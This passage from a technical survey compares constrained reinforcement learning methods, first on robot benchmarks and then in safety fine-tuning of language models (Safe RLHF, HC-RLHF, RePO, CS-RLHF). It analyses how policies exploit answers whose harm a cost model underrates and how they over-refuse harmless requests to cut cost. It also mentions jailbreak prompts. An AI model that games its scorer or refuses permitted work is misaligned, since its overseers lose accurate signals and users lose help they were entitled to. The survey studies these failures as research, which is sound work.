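When FOCOPS and CUP exceeded the limit, they were often slow to get back under it. On CarGoal, FOCOPS took about 40 epochs on average and PPO-Lagrangian about 7. On Ant, CUP took 21 and PPO-Lagrangian 14. But the settings favoured PPO-Lagrangian, whose multiplier had a learning rate of 0.035, the same as CSPO's. FOCOPS and CUP used 0.01, so their multipliers responded more slowly to the same excess. FOCOPS's multiplier also started at 1, and the others at 0.001. The re-runs therefore don't establish that FOCOPS and CUP are inherently slow to recover.

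### CPO and Lagrangian methods on changing tasks

Coursey and colleagues tested CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version of the Lagrangian method as baselines in a study of what happens when a robot's circumstances change during training, so they had no stake in whether CPO or the Lagrangian methods did better. They tuned each method separately for each benchmark, which few of the comparisons above did, and used five seeds.

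Two of the benchmarks are speed-limit tasks in which HalfCheetah or Ant loses or regains legs every million steps. In the third, a robot arm has to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug that stands in the way. The cost is the mug's angle in degrees.

The table gives the final reward for the two running robots and the share of tasks the arm completed. After each result is the total cost during training, averaged over visits to a task.

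| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2,079 / 7,368 | 3,282 / 9,181 | 89% / 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 496 | 2,709 / 886 | 85% / 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 / 831 | 2,676 / 1,010 | 12% / 55,758 |
| PID Lagrangian | 1,488 / 577 | 2,689 / 801 | 1% / 18,057 |

On the running tasks, the three constrained methods earned nearly the same reward. CPO incurred 40% less cost than PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah and 12% less on Ant, a much better result for CPO than on Safety Gym. The PID multiplier reduced cost by 31% on HalfCheetah and 21% on Ant compared with the plain multiplier.

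CPO's one clear weakness was that it had lost more of its earlier performance by the time a robot returned to a condition it had met before. On HalfCheetah, it lost an average of 59% of the reward it had gained on the task, compared with 28% for PPO-Lagrangian and 24% for the PID method.

On the arm tasks, a low cost can be misleading because an arm that accomplishes little has less chance to knock over the mug. The PID method had by far the lowest cost of the four methods, but it completed only 1% of the tasks. CPO completed almost as many tasks as unconstrained PPO with 39% lower cost. However, this reduction is uncertain because CPO's cost had a standard deviation of 92,000 across seeds and tasks, which is larger than its mean.

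Coursey and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty in their own method, Safe EWC, which subtracts five times the cost from the reward and discourages changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. It had the lowest total cost on both running tasks, with about as much reward as the constrained methods. A constrained method may incur cost up to its limit, whereas a large penalty discourages all cost, so this result does not show that Safe EWC solves constrained problems better. On the arm, the same penalty left Safe EWC with a completion rate of 14%.

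### Run time and memory

The main argument for first-order methods is that they need less computation, but few papers time the methods under equal conditions. Coursey and colleagues report that training on a 24-core processor took 4 to 6 hours per seed for HalfCheetah and 12 to 14 hours for Ant, but they don't give separate times for each method. Both robots trained for eight million steps, so switching from HalfCheetah to Ant, with the settings tuned for each, at least doubled the training time.

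In the settings of Belouadah and colleagues, a first-order method makes up to ten passes over 20,000 steps of data in minibatches of 512, or about 400 small gradient steps. CPO runs up to 15 conjugate gradient iterations for the reward gradient and 15 for the cost gradient. This requires up to 30 multiplications by the Fisher matrix, each about as much work as a few gradient evaluations on the same data. By this rough count, CPO's policy update takes several times as much computation as the ten passes if it uses the full batch for each multiplication. The difference in total training time is smaller because every method also has to simulate the 20,000 steps and train its value networks.

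Memory is a weaker reason to prefer first-order methods at this scale, because CPO never stores the Fisher matrix. A policy network for Ant with 105 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 8 outputs has about 11,500 parameters, and the conjugate gradient method needs only a few vectors of that length.

P3O's hinge adds even less work than CSPO's extra gradient evaluation, because it uses cost advantages that PPO-Lagrangian needs too.

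### P3O on a humanoid robot

Wang and colleagues used P3O to train a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The policy turns laser scanner readings directly into motor commands. It receives ten time steps of joint and body movements and a 64-number summary of the scan. A recurrent layer tracks how the scans change over time and feeds into several further layers, so the network is more complex than the two-layer networks in the benchmarks.

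Wang and colleagues did all training in simulation, where they randomized the physics and gradually made the obstacles harder. The value networks also received information that a real robot would lack, such as the exact distance and velocity of the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions.

Three constraints have a limit of zero. One requires the robot to stay at least 0.8 metres from obstacles, and the other two cover joint limits and self-collision. The paper doesn't give their penalty factors, so readers can't reproduce the constraints' relative weights from the text.

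For obstacles, Wang and colleagues designed a cost that begins before the robot gets too close. It comes from control barrier functions, a tool from control theory that keeps a system inside a safe region. Let h be the distance left before the robot reaches the minimum permitted distance. The barrier condition is

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ_B)·h(now),

where γ_B, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining distance that one step may use up. With γ_B = 0.2 and 1 metre left, the robot may get at most 0.2 metres closer in the next step. The cost is the amount by which an action is predicted to break this condition. C3PO applies a similar idea to the slack in the cost limit, but between policy updates instead of between movements. The prediction assumes linear dynamics, which is only an approximation for a walking robot. The paper's list of constraints instead gives a cost of 1 whenever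 the robot is too close, so it is unclear which version the final policy used.

Wang and colleagues compared three policies in simulation. The first used PPO with a proximity penalty in the reward, and the second used P3O. The third, P3O-CBF, also had rewards for comfortable behaviour, such as keeping about 1.2 metres from people and not heading straight at obstacles. The table shows success rates over 30 trials per scenario.

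| Scenario | PPO with a penalty | P3O | P3O-CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-hanging obstacle | 20% | 90% | 83% |
| Narrow passage | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Static pillars | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving humanoids | 56% | 70% | 86% |

P3O's advantage over the penalty in the first two scenarios is too large for chance variation between trials to explain. The advantage could still depend on the size of the penalty. The study includes no other constrained method, so it does not show whether PPO-Lagrangian would have done as well.

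The gain from P3O to P3O-CBF is less certain. P3O-CBF succeeded 18 times in the narrow passage, compared with 10 for P3O, but did slightly worse under the low-hanging obstacle. It is also unclear whether the improvement came from the barrier cost, the comfort rewards or both. The paper first describes the plain P3O policy as identical except for the comfort rewards, then attributes the policy's closer approaches to its cost, which used only distance.

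In another test, Wang and colleagues ran each policy ten times on a 6-metre course and measured how long the robot was within 0.6 metres of an obstacle. The total was 1.7 seconds for PPO, 1.2 for P3O and 0.8 for P3O-CBF. The training constraint allowed no time within 0.8 metres, so all three policies violated it.

Wang and colleagues then ran the policy on the real G1, with all computation on board. The robot walked through a cluttered laboratory without collisions and moved away when a person suddenly approached from behind. They don't report the number of attempts or failures, so the policy's success rate outside simulation is unknown.

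## Language model fine-tuning with a cost model and a multiplier

Developers who fine-tune a language model face a similar constrained problem, because they want helpful answers but must keep harmful ones rare. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. In ordinary RLHF, one score often covers both helpfulness and harm. The constrained version adds a cost model that scores harm separately.

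### From robots to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment merely appends it. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) sets this out formally as a CMDP. For a prompt x and a complete answer y, the reward model gives a score R(x,y) and the cost model a score C(x,y), both after the last token. Training then has to

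maximize E[ R(x,y) ] − β·D_KL(π‖π_ref)

subject to E[ C(x,y) ] ≤ d.

The reference model π_ref is usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. This penalty limits how far the policy drifts from π_ref over all of training, whereas a trust region limits how far the policy moves in one update. Without the penalty, the policy can get high scores from the reward model with answers that people find worse.

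CPO's second-order update would need a lot of memory and computation at this size. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the conjugate gradient method's extra vectors alone would take up about 112 gigabytes, assuming four vectors and 4 bytes per number. Each multiplication by the Fisher matrix, and each step size tried in the line search, would also require running the batch through the model again.

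PPO keeps the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network loaded at once, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. A cost constraint adds the cost model and usually a second value network, when memory is already scarce. Second-order steps are still possible in principle, but the memory load makes first-order methods far more practical.

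### Safe RLHF: separate labels for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the PPO-Lagrangian approach to this problem. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, introduced the labelling scheme and reported a first trial in which cost scores fell.

Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm such as violence and privacy violations. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

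The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer, its loss is

−log σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁·C(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂·C(y₂) ),

where σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term teaches the model to rank answers. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 3 to both leaves it unchanged. The other two terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Without them, the cost model could rank answers perfectly well, but a limit on its average score would have no definite meaning.

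On test data, the cost model ranked pairs correctly 74% to 76% of the time. It classified single answers as safe or unsafe with 96% accuracy in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two.

### The policy update in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning cannot readily enforce this, so they constrained the average cost instead. They set the limit d to 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. Because costs can be negative, very harmless answers can offset harmful ones even with a limit of zero.

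The algorithm adds half the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divides the combined signal by 1+ν, where ν is the multiplier. For a complete answer, this gives

( R − νC )/(1+ν) − (β/2)·log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

As in OmniSafe's version of FOCOPS, the division keeps a large multiplier from producing an equally large step. The weight on the KL penalty stays at β/2, so the penalty becomes stronger relative to the reward as ν rises.

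PPO-Lagrangian would combine the advantages into (A_R − νA_C)/(1+ν) and clip the result once. The formula in the Safe RLHF appendix clips reward and cost separately and takes PPO's minimum for both. The minimum is incorrect for cost, where P3O takes the maximum. With the minimum, the cost term keeps lowering a costly token's probability after its ratio has fallen below the clipping range, and provides no gradient to correct a ratio that has risen above it. The researchers may have run a different formula from the published one.

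The multiplier follows the rule

ln ν ← ln ν + α·ν·( J_C − d ),

where J_C is a moving average of the cost scores. Using the logarithm keeps ν positive, but the factor ν on the right makes the response very uneven. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises ν from 1 to 1.083, but from 0.1 only to 0.1008. If the excess stayed at 2, ν would climb from 1 to about 4 in ten updates and pass 60 in fourteen. The multiplier is thus slow to respond after a long safe period and can grow explosively during a long violation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the ordinary additive rule for the same kind of problem and caps the multiplier.

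The complete loss also has a supervised term on instruction-following examples, which helps to preserve the quality of the answers.

### Results on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples. In each of three rounds, they collected new answers and preferences, retrained the reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the policy. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to make the latest model produce harmful answers.

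Annotators judged 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's answers on the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. When people compared answers directly, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points, respectively.

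These gains are large, but the baseline was a 2023 model that gave harmful answers more than half the time. The comparison with fixed penalties is more informative about the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, trying seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations. A finer search around those two values might have narrowed the gap.

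Labeling helpfulness and harmlessness separately also helped. When the researchers instead trained on overall preferences between the same answers, helpfulness improved, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

### Simpler and multimodal successors

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticizes Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, because it needs two preference models and adjusts the policy and multiplier together. One response is to replace PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs by supervised learning.

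*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) does this and keeps the multiplier. In its experiment, the multiplier rose while the cost exceeded the limit and then fell, as it should. The paper uses a limit of 1.495 because that value gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. This makes the limit another setting to tune, and it no longer represents how much harm is acceptable.

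*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. It keeps the logarithmic update for the multiplier and the division by 1+ν. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

### HC-RLHF: a safety test after training

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from the answers it trains on, so it offers no assurance about new prompts. Chittepu and colleagues' method, HC-RLHF, holds back some prompts for a final test. After training, the model answers them, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

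C̄ + t·S/√n.

C̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the n scores, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, HC-RLHF returns no model. With 4,000 test answers, a standard deviation of 8 and 90% confidence, the margin is about 0.16.

Training uses a much larger margin, so that the model is likely to pass. HC-RLHF requires C̄ + K·S ≤ d, where

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

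and B is the batch size. With batches of 64 answers and the same standard deviation, the margin is about 5.5. In practice, HC-RLHF therefore trains much like Safe RLHF with a lower limit. A multiplier enforces the stricter constraint, and a simpler policy-gradient method replaces PPO and its value networks.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF returns a model that exceeds the cost limit with probability at most δ. The theorem assumes that the average test score is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large sample, and that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set. Users who deliberately look for weaknesses would violate the second assumption.

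In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, every model that HC-RLHF returned met the limit. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% target. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show the test catching an unsafe model.

The researchers also trained LLaMA3.2-3B with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, once at each limit. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, HC-RLHF won 55 times and lost 30 on helpfulness. On harmlessness it won 46 times and lost 29, a difference that could be due to chance. Since HC-RLHF trains with a larger margin, a fairer test would have given Safe RLHF a lower limit too.

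The guarantee is also hard to interpret because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on rankings, without Safe RLHF's two classification terms. This loss does not determine where zero lies on the cost scale, so the theorem bounds an average score, but that average does not measure how many answers are harmful.

### Keeping a multiplier in GRPO

Newer work often uses GRPO, which replaces the value network with comparisons within a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows how this division can cancel the multiplier.

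Suppose a scorer estimates the probability p that an answer to a harmful prompt is harmful, and the reward is 1 − p. Subtracting a penalty νp, where ν is the multiplier, changes the reward to 1 − (1+ν)p. GRPO computes the advantage by dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation. The factor 1+ν scales both, so it cancels. If one answer in four has p = 1 and the others have p = 0, the advantages are −1.73 and 0.58 whether ν is 0 or 9. In Han's experiments with this form of GRPO, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the harm rate was 10.2%, no better than the 8.9% without a constraint.

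Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe the more general case, where reward and cost measure different things. Dividing by the standard deviation of their sum changes the effective weight of every component whenever one multiplier changes. They instead standardize the reward and each cost separately, then combine the results:

A = ν_R·Z_R − Σ_k ν_k·Z_k.

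Here Z_R and Z_k are the standardized reward and costs, and the weights add up to 1. Raising ν_k now has a predictable effect. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, because standardizing changes the relative sizes of reward and cost.

One test applied this method to a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on a driving benchmark. The constraints required the car to avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99% of cases. The table shows how often each method met these constraints on difficult real scenes, and its overall driving scores on real and synthetic scenes.

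| Method | No collision | Drivable area | Direction | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| GRPO, combined then standardized | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, standardized then combined | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 | 0.516 |

The GRPO version that standardizes first improved both scores over the other version, but neither reached 99% on any constraint in these scenes. PPO-Lagrangian reached 99% only on the direction constraint. It did better than GRPO on collisions and on the synthetic scenes, but it requires training a value network.

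*SafeDojo* (2026) also standardizes reward and cost separately, for robots that act on images and written instructions. Its algorithm trains partly on attempts simulated by a learned model of the environment.

### Limits on length and accuracy

The constraint can also be on something other than harm, such as length. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limit the average length of a reasoning model's answers to B tokens in *LACONIC*. The natural cost for an answer of L tokens is L/B − 1, but they found that it drove the model towards extremely short answers.

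Group standardization may help explain the collapse. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards are equal and the answers differ only in length. Standardization then cancels the multiplier, so even a tiny ν favors shorter answers as strongly as a large one. LACONIC avoids much of this by setting the cost of any answer within the limit to zero, while the multiplier still responds to the average length.

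With a limit of 2,000 tokens, LACONIC reduced the average answer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model DeepScaleR from 5,176 tokens to 2,462 on four mathematics benchmarks, while accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. The average was still over the limit, but the test problems differed from the training problems, and the tests allowed much longer answers. Liu and colleagues prove that their modified cost lowers accuracy by at most the token limit divided by the maximum answer length. With a training maximum of about 4,000 tokens, that bound is about 50 percentage points, so the measured drop of 0.8 points is much stronger evidence than the theorem that the method preserves accuracy.

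Performance can also be the constraint instead of the goal, as in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), which shortens answers while keeping performance above a minimum level. Girgis and colleagues rewarded brevity on school mathematics problems, with correctness as a constraint. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with their method solved 80.2% of the problems, compared with 64.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. With 7 billion parameters, the figures were 88.7% and 89.1%. Correctness is easier to check here than harm, because each problem has a known answer.

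### When the cost model is wrong

A multiplier can enforce its limit perfectly and still allow too much harm, because its updates depend only on the scores. Suppose the rate of some event has a limit d, and the scorer overstates that rate by b. When the multiplier settles at a positive value below its cap, the measured rate equals d, so the true rate is d − b. Han's experiments had two limits of 10%, one on harmful answers and one on refusals of harmless requests. The scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the second limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible.

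No policy can achieve that, and the refusal multiplier kept rising even though an independent judge put the refusal rate at only about 2%. The resulting pressure against refusing weakened the limit on harm. In the runs that standardized reward and cost separately, the harm rate was 7.6%, not much better than the 8.9% for ordinary GRPO. After Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled training answers, the harm rate fell to 4.8%.

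The correction mattered because a cost model can rank answers very accurately and still be useless for enforcing a limit if its average score is wrong. When Han distorted another scorer's probabilities without changing their order, inflated scores drove both multipliers to their cap of 10. Deflated scores switched the constraint off, and 12.2% of answers were harmful.

Ordinary classification errors also distort the measured level of harm when harm is rare. Suppose a cost model misclassifies 14% of harmful answers and 14% of harmless ones, roughly the overall error rate in Safe RLHF's later rounds. If 2% of answers are harmful, the model flags about 15% of all answers, and only about one in nine of those flagged is harmful.

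Training can make such errors much more common, because the policy learns to favour answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. Safe RLHF's combined objective has the same form as the policy-space problem in FOCOPS, so leaving aside its supervised term, the ideal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( 2(R − νC)/( β(1+ν) ) ).

With the published β = 0.1 and ν = 1, if the cost model underrates an answer's cost by one point, the answer's relative probability under the ideal policy is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training stops long before it reaches this policy, but it still favors answers whose cost is underrated. Safe RLHF counters this by collecting new labels and retraining the cost model in each round. HC-RLHF's final test uses new prompts but the same cost model, so it cannot detect answers whose cost that model underrates.

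An independent judge is a better check, though judges disagree. In one of Han's corrected runs, a judge given only the text rated 7.1% of answers harmful, while another that was also given the images rated 12.6% harmful. Extrapolating from one person's labels on 200 answers gave 8.2%. The limit was 10%, so the model met it by the first judge's ratings and the human labels, but not by the second judge's ratings.

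### Refusal as a cheap way to lower cost

A refusal usually has a low cost whatever the request, so a policy can meet a cost limit by refusing too often. Suppose an answer to a harmless medical question scores 2 points higher on helpfulness than a refusal, but the cost model rates it 1 point riskier. With the multiplier at ν = 1, the answer is the better choice, but at ν = 3 the refusal is. The multiplier may have risen because of other, dangerous requests, but it applies to this one too.

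In Safe RLHF, the multiplier falls once the average cost is below the limit, which reduces the pressure to refuse. The final model's large gain in helpfulness also suggests that it did not refuse everything. But Dai and colleagues did not report a separate refusal rate for harmless requests, and their evaluation prompts focused on safety.

Han measured refusals on 100 harmless queries that look risky. Instructing the untrained 2-billion-parameter model to decline harmful requests reduced its harm rate from 17.1% to 5.0%, but it then refused 25% of the harmless queries. The model trained with corrected scores had a similar harm rate of 4.8% and refused 4% of them, compared with 1.3% for ordinary GRPO. The paper's headline refusal rate of at most 2% includes another 300 harmless queries, which the models almost never refused.

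A separate limit on refusals makes the downside of caution explicit, but in these runs its multiplier stayed near zero once the scores were correct. The reward for useful answers to harmless requests was then enough to keep refusals under 10%.

### Use in released models

These experiments involved research models with at most 8 billion parameters. Han and the groups of Dai, Chittepu and Girgis report no deployed product trained with such a constraint. The closest case they mention is Llama 2, which Meta trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and released in 2023. Chittepu and colleagues say in one place that it uses the safety model as a constraint and in another that it combines the two scores heuristically. Dai and colleagues class it among methods that need manually adjusted weights, so it is not a clear example of a constrained objective with a learned multiplier.

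## Per-prompt penalties and switching for language models

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose the limit is 0 and a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −3 and +1. The average is −1, so the model meets the limit even though its second answer is harmful. Replacing negative costs with zero before averaging prevents this. The average is then 0.5, and only a model with no harmful answers can meet the limit.

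Safe RLHF is open to this problem, since a single refusal with a cost of −10 offsets ten answers with a cost of +1.

### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation". Their algorithm, RePO, aims for a cost of at most zero on every answer to every prompt. Most methods settle for a limit on the average because, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* explains, a separate condition on every possible answer is hard to satisfy with a neural network. RePO folds all these conditions into one penalty and maximizes

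E[ R(x,y) − κ·max( 0, C(x,y) ) ] − β·D_KL(π‖π_ref).

P3O applies its hinge to the average cost, whereas RePO applies a hinge to each answer's cost and then averages the results. In the example, P3O's hinge would be zero and RePO's average would be 0.5.

The penalty factor κ grows during training. After each batch, RePO sets

κ ← min( κ_max, κ + α·(batch average of max(0, C)) ).

Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, which falls when the policy is under the limit, κ never falls. It rises after every batch that contains a harmful answer until it reaches the cap.

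Peng and colleagues prove that the penalized problem is equivalent to the problem with the condition on every answer if κ can grow without limit. But a language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so it cannot meet the condition exactly if any harmful answer exists, and κ would rise forever without the cap. RePO can therefore make harmful answers rarer but cannot rule them out.

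The cap also determines which harmful answers the penalty can deter. If a harmful answer earns 2 points more reward than a safe one and has a cost of 1, κ must exceed 2. If its cost is only 0.01, κ must exceed 200.

### From the penalty to the update

RePO divides each batch into safe and harmful answers. For safe answers it maximizes PPO's clipped reward term L_R, and for harmful ones it maximizes

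( L_R − κL_C )/(1+κ),

where L_C is the clipped cost term. This resembles CRPO's rule of raising reward when the cost is acceptable and lowering cost otherwise. However, CRPO chooses once for the whole policy and RePO chooses for each answer. Harmful answers also keep some weight on reward, which shrinks as κ grows. As in the published Safe RLHF formula, L_C uses PPO's minimum where a cost term needs a maximum.

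This update does not follow the gradient of the penalized objective. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a harmful answer or a safe one. The harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.5, and the safe one has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.1. The safe answer scores higher under the objective once κ exceeds 4.

The safe answer has a reward advantage of −1 and no cost term, so its probability falls. The harmful answer has a cost advantage of 0.3, and dividing by 1+κ keeps the penalty on it from exceeding 0.3, so it becomes more likely however large κ is. With costs of 5 and −10, the penalty could reach 7.5 and the update would favor the safe answer, so the flaw mainly affects borderline answers. RePO also multiplies L_R and L_C by user-chosen constants, and a larger constant on cost would help.

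Rectifying each cost also biases the average upward when the cost model makes random errors, because errors that tend to cancel in an ordinary average no longer do so once negative values are set to zero. If the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, answers with a true cost of 0 have an average rectified cost of about 0.8.

### RePO on Llama and Alpaca

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B and Alpaca-7B on the Safe RLHF dataset, using its released reward and cost models. The baselines were Safe RLHF and SACPO, the stepwise method based on DPO. The comparison on Llama is fairer because they trained all three methods themselves. The table shows the change in average reward, the average cost, and the share of safe answers according to the cost model and GPT-4. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the starting model, and how often it preferred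 the starting model.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | GPT-4 preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | 44.0% / 23.1% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | 40.7% / 30.8% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | 65.3% / 9.5% |

Safe RLHF's average cost is far below zero, yet the cost model rates 23% of its answers harmful, so low-cost answers are offsetting harmful ones in the average. RePO gave more safe answers and had a higher reward. But its average cost was also much lower, so a stricter limit might have closed part of the gap for Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues treat this comparison as an ablation of the rectified cost, although the two methods also adjust their penalties by different rules.

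Another experiment tests offsetting more directly. It starts from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were harmful. Training with a limit on the average cost did not make the model safer, while RePO reduced the number of harmful answers.

On Alpaca-7B, RePO raised the share of safe answers from 44.0% to 96.1% according to the cost model, and from 23.7% to 72.0% according to GPT-4, which judged a largely different set of prompts. The baselines in this comparison were models released by other teams, so differences in training could explain RePO's lead over them.

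*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, rather than only the average or each answer separately, and solves the problem with optimal transport.

### A fixed penalty and a new cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the penalty factor constant. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

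J_R − κ·max( 0, J_C − d )

with a KL penalty towards the reference model. The hinge applies to the average cost, so answers can offset one another again. Costs now lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much a single answer can offset. But if d were 0.5, the threshold that the researchers use for single answers, half the answers could have a cost of 1 as long as the rest had a cost of 0. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average, and argue that a condition on every answer would make optimization brittle.

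They also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model, which learns partly from rankings. They say the rankings can push a harmless answer's score above zero merely because other harmless answers are safer. Their example holds the safest answer's score fixed. If training could lower that score too, both answers could stay below zero in the right order.

The new cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. People checked its judgments of 1,000 CS-RLHF answers and found that 56 of the 898 it had classified as safe were unsafe.

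Pandit and colleagues report that the older cost model wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe answers among 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test set. Its overall accuracy was 58%, compared with the 85% to 96% its developers had reported. Such a large gap suggests that the two teams scored the model's outputs differently or used different thresholds.

### How certifiable is CS-RLHF?

The main theorem assumes that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. If κ is at least R_max/ε, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy. Unlike the exactness theorem for P3O, the proof does not require convexity or a zero duality gap, so it can apply to neural networks.

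However, the proof assumes that the best feasible policy has a nonnegative average reward. Suppose R_max = 1, ε = 0.1 and κ = 10. A safe answer has a reward of −1 and meets the limit exactly, while a risky answer has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15. After the penalty, the risky answer scores −0.5 and the safe answer still scores −1. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward therefore always gives the risky answer and exceeds the limit by more than ε. Requiring κ ≥ 2R_max/ε prevents this.

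Even the corrected theorem gives no guarantee for a trained model, because it applies to the exact maximizer of the objective, which PPO may not find, and leaves out the KL penalty. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate κ by trial, without knowing R_max. If rewards could reach 10, keeping the excess below 0.05 would require κ = 200 under their formula and 400 under the corrected one.

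In the tests, κ = 30 already made all answers safe according to the cost model, but it greatly reduced helpfulness. Once a hinge penalty is exact, raising κ further should not change the best policy, so the loss of helpfulness probably comes from overshooting, as in the small P3O example with a large κ.

The bound also applies only to the average score from the cost model. That same cost model classified 14 of CS-RLHF's answers as unsafe on 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards. The word "certifiable" better describes Chittepu and colleagues' HC-RLHF, because that method tests the trained model on held-out prompts.

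CS-RLHF comes closer to a guarantee when it chooses among several answers after training. For each prompt, the model writes N candidates, and the algorithm picks the one with the highest R − κ·max(0, C − d). If at least one candidate is within the limit, a large enough κ ensures that the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. This bound holds for each prompt and needs no assumption about training, but it depends on the cost model. Discarding every candidate over the limit would be stricter and wouldn't need κ.

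A human expert judged the answers that CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF selected from ten candidates for each of 80 prompts. The expert rated 76 of CS-RLHF's answers safe and 73 both safe and helpful, compared with 49 and 44 of Safe RLHF's.

### Fixed penalty against multiplier

Pandit and colleagues object that Lagrangian methods guarantee safety only on average over many policies, and that averaging the parameters of large models isn't useful. The first objection doesn't apply to every Lagrangian method, since *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence for the final policy of a modified version.

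The paper's strongest evidence for the fixed penalty is an experiment that combined each cost model with each training objective. The table gives the share of answers people judged safe, then the share they judged both safe and helpful.

| Cost model | Safe RLHF's multiplier | Fixed hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0% / 59.2% | 70.3% / 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | 75.3% / 65.6% | 93.6% / 90.3% |

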